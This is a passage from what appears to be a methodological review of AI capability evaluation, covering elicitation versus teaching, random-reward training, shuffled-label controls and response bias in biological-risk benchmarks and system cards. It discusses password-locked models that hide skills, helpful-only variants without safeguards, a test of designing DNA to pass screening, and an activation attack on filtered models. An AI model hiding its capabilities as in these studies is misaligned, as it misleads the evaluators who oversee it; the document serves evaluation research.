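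Another toy model shows how one example can unlock a broad skill. Suppose a model has eight possible rules for answering, and each gives a different answer to a certain question. The correct answer to that question identifies the right rule, which the model can then apply to everything else. Identifying the rule takes log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. Donoway and colleagues compare this with asking a model "What is 2 + 2?" The model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". It can already produce all of these replies, and one example may be enough to show which kind to give.

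"Always answer yes" can also be one of the eight rules. A demonstration whose correct answer is "yes" fits both that rule and the rule of answering correctly, so it does little to separate skill from habit. An evaluator with few demonstrations should therefore include some for which the model's default answer is wrong, such as questions whose correct answer is "no" if the model defaults to "yes".

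The third toy model is about format. A task may require a fixed phrase such as "The answer is" before the answer. A model learns the phrase quickly, and the few bits this takes are then spread over more and more examples, so the average EDL falls. The skill itself may take much longer to learn. With a small training set, a model that still has to be taught the skill can therefore look as if it only needs elicitation.

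Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, or teaching the format separately, to avoid counting the fixed phrase. Neither method removes a response bias, because a preference for "yes" or for option A affects the answer itself. They acknowledge that EDL measures only how much a model's predictions improve, not how the model improves them.

A low EDL can also hide an important skill that applies to few questions. If training saves 1 bit on 2% of the test questions and nothing on the others, the average saving is 0.02 bits per question. An evaluator worried about a narrow dangerous skill would need to measure EDL on questions that require it.

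### Whether the answer was already within reach

Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and capability creation on which answers were already within the model's reach, so they start from its original probabilities. Many training methods reward good answers while penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The best balance between the two is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp[R(x, y)/β] / Z.

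In this formula, p₀ is the original model's probability of answer *y* to question *x*, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Li and Liu call this a free-energy account because physicists use the same mathematics to balance energy against entropy.

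For two possible answers, *a* and *b*, the formula gives

ln[q(a)/q(b)] = ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 2% of the time and one wrong answer 98% of the time. The correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With β at 1, training raises the correct answer's share to only 5%. With β at 0.2 it reaches 75%, and at 0.1 it reaches 99.8%. A score can therefore rise from near zero to near perfect even though training has only made an existing answer more common. Fine-tuning on demonstrations works the same way, except that the demonstrations, rather than the reward, determine which answers become more likely.

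Li and Liu divide answers into four regimes. Some are already common, and training makes them more reliable. Others are rare but appear if the model makes enough attempts. A third group depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling won't find it, although a search that saves partial solutions might. The model can't produce the last group without new information or a different kind of training.

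The natural test is to sample the model many times before fine-tuning it. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 200 attempts. But if a task needs ten steps and the model takes each one correctly 10% of the time, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts.

This test is useful for programs and proofs, but not for short answers. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of choosing the correct one at least once in ten attempts. The test would therefore count every multiple-choice answer as within reach and classify even newly taught chemistry as elicitation. Li and Liu offer their account as a way of thinking about training and do not support it with experiments. They also say there is no single way to measure what a model can reach.

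### Where the two accounts disagree

EDL and the free-energy account often agree, because an answer that is unlikely at the start also takes more bits to send. Sending a demonstration takes 5.6 bits if the model gives it a probability of one in fifty, and about 20 bits if the probability is one in a million.

The sampling test and EDL would disagree about a model that learns 1,000 unrelated yes/no facts. Suppose the model starts at even odds on each fact, and the test asks about the same facts in different words. By the sampling test, this is elicitation, because the model could already say "yes" or "no" to every question. But the EDL approaches 1,000 bits as the model learns all the facts, which points to teaching. EDL gives the more sensible answer, since the model had no way of knowing the facts before.

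Password-locked models can produce the opposite disagreement. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely found a good solution to reinforce. The skill was largely inaccessible by sampling, yet one or two demonstrations could bring out most of it, which suggests that little information was missing. Li and Liu's definition could count this skill as accessible because it also allows a limited amount of training. However, they don't specify how much, and a measure such as EDL would be needed to set the limit.

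The learned preference for "yes" would count as elicitation under both accounts, because neither measures whether the model's answers depend more on the question than they did before fine-tuning.

### Training on shuffled labels

A matching control would keep all the training questions and answers but pair them at random. Shuffling preserves the subject matter, the format and the share of "yes" answers, and removes only the information about which answer belongs to which question.

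The evaluator would train one copy of the model on the correct pairs and another on the shuffled pairs, with the same settings, and test both on new questions with correct answers. The gain then has two parts:

A_correct − A₀ = (A_shuffled − A₀) + (A_correct − A_shuffled)

Suppose a model always answers "no" on a test where "yes" is right 70% of the time, so it scores 30% before training. Training on shuffled labels makes it always answer "yes", which raises its score to 70%. Training on correct labels instead makes it right on 90% of the "yes" questions and 50% of the "no" questions, for a score of 78%. So 40 points of the 48-point gain didn't require correct labels.

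The correctly trained copy still learned a meaningful amount. Its balanced accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, while the shuffled copy's stayed at 50%. The evaluator should therefore compare the two copies' hits and false alarms as well as their scores.

| Training on shuffled labels | Training on correct labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, but d′ doesn't | Same result | The model learned an answer preference |
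| Accuracy and d′ both rise | Little further gain | Training unlocked a skill without needing correct labels |
| Neither rises | Accuracy and d′ both rise | Correct labels taught a skill or showed the model which skill to use |

The second row describes a real possibility. Min, Lyu and colleagues found that few-shot prompts kept most of their benefit even with random labels, and training on uninformative answers can help too. Greenblatt and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning their password-locked models on answers from the weak model that those models already imitated. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so even poor demonstrations may recover a little of the locked capability.

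The third row still doesn't separate elicitation from teaching, but EDL can help because the shuffled copy has made a simple answer preference less likely. A small EDL would then suggest that the model already had most of the skill, while a large one would suggest that fine-tuning taught it.

Shuffling can also harm a model's performance. With four equally common options, three quarters of the shuffled answers are wrong, and long training on them may teach a model to ignore the questions. The shuffled copy would then score too low, making the correct pairs seem to matter more than they do. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing both copies at several points during training and repeating the experiment with different shuffles. Shuffling is more harmful for programming tasks, because it pairs each problem with a solution to a different one.

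An evaluator can test for a particular shortcut by restricting how the labels are shuffled. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of flawed and repaired functions, the repaired one was usually longer. Shuffling labels only among functions of similar length would preserve the link between length and label. If the copy trained on the correct labels still did better than the copy trained on the shuffled ones, it must have learned something besides length.

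In one experiment of this kind, Donoway and colleagues randomly permuted the training labels, and EDL fell to near zero. Permuting the labels doesn't change how many there are of each, so learning how common each answer was can't explain the large amounts of information they measured in teaching. The result's implications for elicitation are less clear. A bias worth 15 bits would be negligible next to a task that requires thousands of bits, but in the example above it was enough to raise accuracy by 40 points. The summary of the experiment doesn't give the accuracy after training on permuted labels, which would show whether the model had learned such a bias.

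Researchers at Anthropic used a similar comparison for prompts. Their baseline was a few-shot prompt with random labels, and their ceiling was one with correct labels. They also tested labels the model had produced itself over several rounds, using its predictions from each round as examples for the next.

The same three conditions would be useful in fine-tuning. The model's own labels can't supply facts it lacks, so if training on them raised d′, that would be evidence that much of the skill was already there. If only the correct labels raised d′, it would be more likely that fine-tuning had taught the skill, although the model's own labels might have been too poor to bring out a latent one. In reinforcement learning, random rewards are the counterpart to shuffled labels.

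## Why can training on random rewards improve a model?

Most reinforcement learning for maths and programming uses rewards that a program can check. The model writes several responses to a question, and the checker gives 1 to each response with the right final answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. GRPO, the method in most of the studies below, compares each response with the others in its group:

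A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, A is 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes every word of a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a coin toss sets the rewards instead of the checker, A no longer depends on which responses are correct.

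### Maths gains without correct rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open maths model, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
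| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

By the logic of the shuffled-label control, about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards did not require the rewards to be correct. But Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

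Part of Qwen's gain may reflect a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including one by this team, report lower starting scores than standard evaluations do.

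### Clipping, leaked problems and lucky wrong answers

When a fair coin decides each reward, any set of rewards is as likely as its exact opposite, which would push the model the other way. The average push from the rewards is therefore zero, so researchers have looked for something else that could favour good answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest clipping as an explanation. Clipping is a rule that limits how far one update can move a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before the rule applies, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do.

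In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the larger signal averages to zero, while a small but consistent correction could add up. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) also reports maths gains with clipping switched off, but its rewards were not random because they favoured particular formats and lengths.

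Another explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on MATH-500 problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in that benchmark. It completed the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2%. Random rewards might therefore have made the model better at recalling answers.

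Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved its score, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly lowered it. This is good evidence that a leak inflated the MATH-500 results, but weaker evidence that random rewards can bring out only memorised answers, because long calculations don't test every maths skill the model may have.

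Chen and colleagues object that a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% with random rewards, before its training became unstable. A smaller Qwen maths model, which may also have been trained on the test, did not make similar gains, so a leak isn't enough to produce a gain. But the Llama model's base and teacher had both been trained on MATH-500 material, so its result doesn't show that random rewards work without a leak.

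Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. If *n* of *G* responses are correct, they calculate that random rewards lose this much of the useful signal on average:

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. The loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have provided, because a coin flip is as likely to reward a wrong answer as a correct one. The formula can help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

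*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### Two models trained on identical responses

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between responses could explain why some models benefit more. They used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. The earlier version was saved at the end of pretraining on mostly web text, and the later one after training on another 5 billion tokens of a more selective mix that included maths.

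Each version wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic word problems, and a coin toss decided the reward for each response. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets of responses, with the same rewards, and repeated this 16 times. They tested the trained models on 200 other problems.

| Version that wrote the responses | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
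|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

For each set of responses, the coin flips assigned rewards to the same wrong answers for both versions, so rewarding wrong answers by chance can't explain why the two versions gained differently. Clipping can't explain it either, because this experiment didn't use it. Mao and colleagues conclude that the result also depends on the model being trained.

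The statistical evidence for larger gains is limited. Of six comparisons planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, both versions trained on the earlier version's responses, and the later version's score changed more, whether up or down.

The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers extracted the answers. A model sometimes answered the problem and then invented another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented problem. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier version scored 41.5% before training and the later version scored 14.5%. After training, the earlier version averaged 29% or 21%, depending on whose responses it had trained on, while the later version averaged 38% or 39%. The two versions still responded differently to identical training,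 but the later one's average only approached the earlier one's score before training.

### Training on random words

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the training questions. They took a version of OLMo-2 from later in its training, which initially scored 20.5%, and gave it random rewards for its responses to five kinds of input. Four kinds kept a template that told the model to solve the maths problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The final test always used real maths problems with this template.

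| Training input | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that fell to 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maths problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Maths problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens inside the template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
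| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With random tokens alone, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%. With the template around them, one run reached 68.5%, although the model saw no real problems in that training. The template alone may have made the model write something like mathematical reasoning, which the random rewards then happened to strengthen in some runs and damage in others.

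This is better evidence that the template makes a model change than that it makes the model improve. Half the runs with random tokens inside the template moved by more than ten points, up or down, while none of the runs on random tokens alone did. Four runs with the template made large gains and none without it did, but that difference could be chance. The researchers had also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the random tokens used alone, so the template wasn't the only difference.

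Two other models showed a similar pattern. Four of eight runs of Qwen2.5-7B and one of eight runs of Llama 3.1 8B gained more than ten points with random tokens inside the template. No run of either model gained that much with random tokens alone.

### What "reachability" measures

Mao and colleagues use these experiments to argue for a measure they call reachability. It is the highest average score that a model could reach with any permitted training method and a fixed amount of training:

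Reach(model) = maximum over permitted methods of the average score after training

The researchers must specify which methods are permitted and what information those methods may use. They can't try every method, so they measure the average gain from one, random-reward training. This average is a lower limit on the gain the model could reach without feedback about correct answers.

Models with the same current score can reach different scores through training. Two early versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test, but after training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

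The researchers describe three stages in OLMo-2's development. A "dormant" model hardly improves with either correct or random rewards. A "receptive" model improves only with correct rewards. OLMo-2 was at this stage at the end of pretraining, when correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. An "autodidactic", or self-taught, model also improves with random rewards. OLMo-2 was at this stage shortly after pretraining, when random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average.

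The last stage was not stable. Across twelve versions from that later part of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded ten points for only three versions. In the experiment with ordinary maths problems above, the average score fell by 6.6 points. A loss is little evidence about reachability, because leaving the model untrained would have kept its score the same.

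The researchers also prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Two training runs with the same coin tosses and other random choices but different answer keys would produce the same model, even if one key were nonsense, because nothing in the training uses the key.

The proof doesn't show that the finished skill existed before training because, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, the model can still learn from the prompts and its own responses. The proof also doesn't distinguish a skill from a bias. It would still hold if random updates happened to make a model answer "yes" to every question, which could raise its score on a test where most of the correct answers are "yes".

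### Choosing the best run

With ordinary maths problems, only 3 of the 32 runs gained more than ten points, and 15 fell to 5% or less. Finding the run that scored 78% required the answer key, so an evaluator who keeps that run and discards the others has used information about correct answers, even though the training did not.

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of *N* finished models adds at most log₂ *N* bits of information about the answer key, or 5 bits for 32 runs. They point out that this doesn't limit the gain, because a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. They also note that the proof doesn't cover training settings chosen with the help of scored results, and they had used 1,224 exploratory runs to help choose their learning rate and one other setting.

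Their answer is correct but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose random training makes half of all runs always answer "yes" and the other half always answer "no". On the earlier test, where "yes" is right for 70% of questions, the "yes" runs score 70% and the "no" runs score 30%, for an average of 50%. No run has learned anything from the questions, but an evaluator who picks the best run gets a score of 70%. By picking that run, the evaluator supplies the information that "yes" is the more common answer.

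Arithmetic is different, because no constant answer would score well, and 5 bits can't contain the answers to 200 problems. The run that scored 78% must have worked most of them out. This is good evidence that limited training can make this model do arithmetic, but poor evidence that random rewards usually have that effect. The average over all runs is the right measure of the usual effect. Testing the chosen run on new problems would correct for luck on the test questions, but the choice would still depend on an answer key. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing a run without the key, for instance the one that answers repeated questions most consistently.

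### When the default is a way of working

Shao and colleagues found that training on random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often when solving maths problems, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses used code, and those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its responses used code.

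If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90% of responses would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and using it every time would have raised it to 60.9%. Training on random rewards raised the score to about 71%, so more frequent use of code explains at most about half of the gain. The rest could come from better use of code, better recall of leaked problems or better-formatted answers. Still, the habit of using code probably matters, because adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the score by 15 points without any training.

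This model already wrote code by default, and training amplified that default. Its answers still depended on the questions, because code written for one problem will rarely give the right answer to another. Training can therefore elicit a skill by amplifying a default, provided the default is a way of working, such as reasoning step by step, rather than an answer, such as "yes".

Reversing the answer key or removing the question can show whether a gain comes from a useful way of working or from an amplified default answer. A gain from a useful way of working should change under both tests in the same way as a gain from an unlocked skill. Recall of leaked answers also depends on the question, but it fails on new problems.

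It is less clear what changed in OLMo-2. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to combine skills it already had, or just to produce correct responses more reliably. In their main set of experiments with random rewards, 15 arithmetic runs ended with scores of at least 50%. All 15 fell below 50% when the researchers also required the answer on a marked line, as the prompt had asked. In a similar run, the model correctly worked out $60 in change but left out the marker. So the training produced more right answers without teaching the model to follow the requested format.

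### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Shao and colleagues regard their results as further evidence that reinforcement learning mostly triggers abilities the base model already has, at least with the amounts of training common in open research. One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*, is

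1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only the first.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. According to Mao and colleagues, the study showed that trained models did better when given few attempts, but base models could solve a wider range of problems when given many. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that training after pretraining amplified patterns the model had already learned.

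Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their newly generated arithmetic problems. Training with correct rewards raised the model's accuracy above what the base model achieved with 16 attempts per problem. That suggests more than a small improvement in reliability, but 16 attempts can easily miss solutions that the base model rarely finds. A solution it finds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. Making such a solution common would still count as elicitation under Li and Liu's definition.

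It is also hard to tell how much arithmetic correct rewards taught OLMo-2. In the version taken at the end of pretraining, they raised the average arithmetic score from 2.5% to 82%, while random rewards did little. But before this training, that version already scored 41.5% when the researchers ignored the extra questions it invented. About half of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning when to stop writing.

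Programming gives a clearer example of how a low score can understate what training can bring out. One later version of OLMo-2 solved none of 200 programming problems when it always chose its most likely next word. After training with correct rewards, it solved between 20.5% and 27% across four runs. With random rewards, one of eight runs reached 19% and the rest stayed at or near zero. The successful random run suggests that much of the skill was already close to usable, though correct rewards brought it out far more reliably.

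Reinforcement learning may be more likely to add a skill when the rewards guide the model through steps it would rarely complete by chance. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that rewarding intermediate progress can make learning possible where rewarding only the final answer fails. On a task like the earlier ten-step example, a model would almost never earn a reward for the final answer, but it could earn one for the first step, and training could then build on that step.

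## Do dangerous-capability evaluations check for response bias?

Before a developer releases a new model, its staff and outside testers often check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Evaluators worry most about missing a dangerous skill, so published guidance for these tests focuses on bringing out everything a model can do and covers scores that are too high in less depth. The best public example of a check for inflated scores comes from a research project on multiple-choice biology questions.

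In its protocol, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis in advance and run a pilot study. It also asks them to keep test items out of any training data, fix obvious failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report negative results as well as positive ones. The institute's public summary of the protocol, which links to a longer checklist, mentions neither input-removal tests nor response bias.

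A baseline shows the size of a gain without identifying its cause. A leakage check can catch memorised answers, but it can't detect a preference for "yes". The evaluator could add the missing control to the pilot study with little extra work by running the same items a second time without the input that determines the correct answer.

METR (2024), an independent group that tests AI models, published an example protocol for measuring how well models act on their own, and suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with other capability tests. Evaluators sometimes treat a failure as spurious, meaning that it came from a fixable problem, such as a broken tool, rather than a lack of skill. METR warns that if some of those failures were real, the result will overestimate the model's capability.

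Passes can be spurious too. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and the evaluators examine the 60 failures and set aside 10 as spurious. The score rises from 40% to 44% (40 of 90). If 10 of the passes were lucky guesses, the correct score is 33% (30 of 90), but evaluators who examine only the failures won't discover this.

### Refusals, tools and repeated attempts

Developers publish system cards alongside new models to describe how they tested them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a long chapter on chemical and biological risks. For the tests on known weapons, Anthropic got several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look weaker. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model generally used that version too, with web search and research tools. On a task about designing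 RNA sequences, the final version had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts. The chapter describes no fine-tuning of the model on dangerous tasks.

Removing safeguards can change more than refusals. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its experts noticed, such as over-optimistic plans, were more pronounced in the helpful-only version. That version also still refused occasionally. Similarly, in Cichoń and Dmitruk's code tests, removing refusals mostly changed the variants' default answers. Evaluators who compare a helpful-only model with an ordinary one should therefore check both for response bias.

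SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, made a cleaner comparison in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested variants of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. With the separate screening programs switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on one dangerous task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Those refusals would hide any skill the updated variant had, but SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards, as it did in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

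OpenAI sensibly runs capability tests at its models' maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. But more reasoning can also help a model exploit clues in the answer options, as it sometimes did in experiments by Balepur and colleagues. Evaluators who raise the reasoning effort should therefore raise it in the control too.

When the grader is lenient, repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past DNA manufacturers' safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, and only once. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might, and plans to retire the test. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of bad designs, a model with no skill has a 34% chance of at least one pass in eight attempts. One pass is therefore weak evidence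 until someone has checked the design.

### Measures that ignore a constant answer

Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological risks reports no test with the input removed and no separate rates of hits and false alarms. However, two of its tests use measures that a constant answer can't raise.

In the first, the model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. The score is the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the variants, so giving them all a 90% chance would score no better than guessing. Anthropic compares the result with that of a simple method based on ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. The comparison shows whether the language model adds anything to what a general protein model already picks up.

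The RNA task also uses a rank measure. The model predicts the unknown function of a set of sequences, and its score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the laboratory measurements. This compares only their order, so adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the score. The model also has to propose new sequences, and its score for this part depends on how well the best one works. A fixed habit, such as making small changes to the best example in the data, could raise this score. Comparing the model with a program that makes such changes at random would show how much of the design score requires any understanding of the sequences.

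Both tasks use unpublished data, so memorization is unlikely to explain a high score. A model could still use shortcuts, because it can raise a rank-based score by relying on any feature that correlates with the right answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests it uses to assess capability levels from "additional informational assessments". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the card's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis.

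Bio-Probe's format would make a bias check easy. If two thirds of the hypotheses turn out to be supported, a model that always answers "67%" has a lower average squared error (0.22) than one that always answers "50%" (0.25), but both have an AUC of 0.5. The evaluator could also delete the description of the experiment, leaving only the hypothesis, to see how well its wording alone predicts the answer.

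Other tests in OpenAI's recent documents also leave less room for guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended test on laboratory protocols, a virology test in which more than one option can be right, and a prediction task on the same kind of virus shell. A test's format can reduce bias, but it doesn't show whether the developer also ran the test without the decisive input.

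### Biology questions with the questions removed

WMDP-Bio is a public benchmark of 1,273 expert-written, four-option questions on biological knowledge that is harmless itself but related to weapons. Researchers often use it to judge whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to exclude texts about dangerous biology, and used WMDP-Bio to test whether the models trained on the filtered data lacked that knowledge.

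They first gave three other models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%, compared with 25% by chance. Llama 3.3's score is unlikely to come from memorizing the benchmark, because its training data ends in December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out. Always picking the longest option scores 46%.

Without seeing the questions, all three models chose the right answer on the same 405, or 31.8%. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so they must have been finding many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They then tested their own models on both sets, this time with the questions included.

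| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage a classifier rescued documents that looked harmless. (The strong filter's figures don't quite fit together, since the two subsets imply 39.3% overall and not 39.9%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

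The unfiltered model beat chance by 28 points on the full benchmark and by 18 on the robust questions. An evaluator who reported only the full-benchmark result would make the model look considerably more knowledgeable than the robust questions suggest.

The robust set also contains clues. By subtraction, the three models that saw only the answer options got 34%, 29% and 27% of its questions right. Those figures are close to chance partly because O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that all three models answered correctly. A different model might find clues that these three missed.

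### Shortcuts that need some biology

The shortcuts themselves seem to depend on biological knowledge. When biology was filtered out of the training data, the strong filter cut the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points and on the robust ones by 8.5. The weak filter cut them by 16.5 and 9.3 points. If the shortcut questions depended only on clues such as length, filtering should have made little difference to them, because a model can pick the longest answer without knowing what a virus is. O'Brien and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is this reference's own inference.

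One of the printed examples is a question about what an enzyme does when influenza copies itself. A model shown only the answer options could choose the correct one because it is the longest, or because it is the only one that describes how such viruses normally reproduce. These two clues often occur together, and the correct option is the longest in three of the four printed examples.

The drop may also be larger on the shortcut questions because the unfiltered model scored much higher on them, so its score had further to fall. The strong filter removed 50% of the margin above chance on the shortcut questions and 47% on the robust ones, while the weak filter removed 34% and 51%, respectively. The results therefore show that the shortcut questions depend substantially on biology, but not that they depend on it more than the robust ones do. The shortcut questions may also include many easy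 ones that the unfiltered model could answer without using any clue.

Deleting all 405 questions therefore discards some evidence of knowledge, because recognising the one true statement among four is evidence of knowledge even when the model never saw the question. The robust score is the safer measure of what a model can do with a question, but an evaluator who wants to rule out dangerous knowledge should look at both scores.

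O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored low because the filter had removed multiple-choice material from their training data, leaving them with less practice at the format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. The unfiltered model's score on the robust set rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at almost 10 points. Lack of practice therefore can't explain much of the gap on the robust questions. They didn't report the same check for the shortcut questions.

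### Taking the options away

In the fill-in version, the researchers attach each of the four answers to the question separately, without showing the model a list of options. The answer with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's choice. The researchers exclude 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, leaving 1,076.

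The averaging matters because long answers have lower total probabilities. A 5-token answer with a probability of 50% per token has a total probability of about 3%, while a 20-token answer with 70% per token has about 0.08%. The short answer would score higher on total probability, even though the long one has a higher probability per token. Averaging removes this bias, but a familiar phrase can still score higher than an unfamiliar one regardless of the question. An evaluator could measure that preference by scoring the same answers without the question.

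The filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust multiple-choice questions, but they fell to chance on the fill-in version. They probably gained some of that margin by comparing the options. But the fill-in version is also harder, so a model with a little knowledge might beat chance only when it can see the options.

The clearest case of scores rising without the underlying knowledge came from an attack on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues tuned a change to the models' internal activations on 32 multiple-choice questions until it produced correct answers. The change also worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions, but a version tuned for the fill-in test failed. They suspect that the attack made the models better at the multiple-choice format in general. The filter had kept most of the relevant knowledge out of the models, so there was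 little for the attack to unlock. An evaluator who knew nothing about the training and used only multiple-choice questions could easily have mistaken the higher scores for a latent capability.

The researchers also trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to make the models even less capable, but scores on the biology tests often improved. They think the texts may have made the models more attuned to biological language and so better at exploiting clues. If that is right, a gain after training on biology texts doesn't show that a model has learned correct biology.

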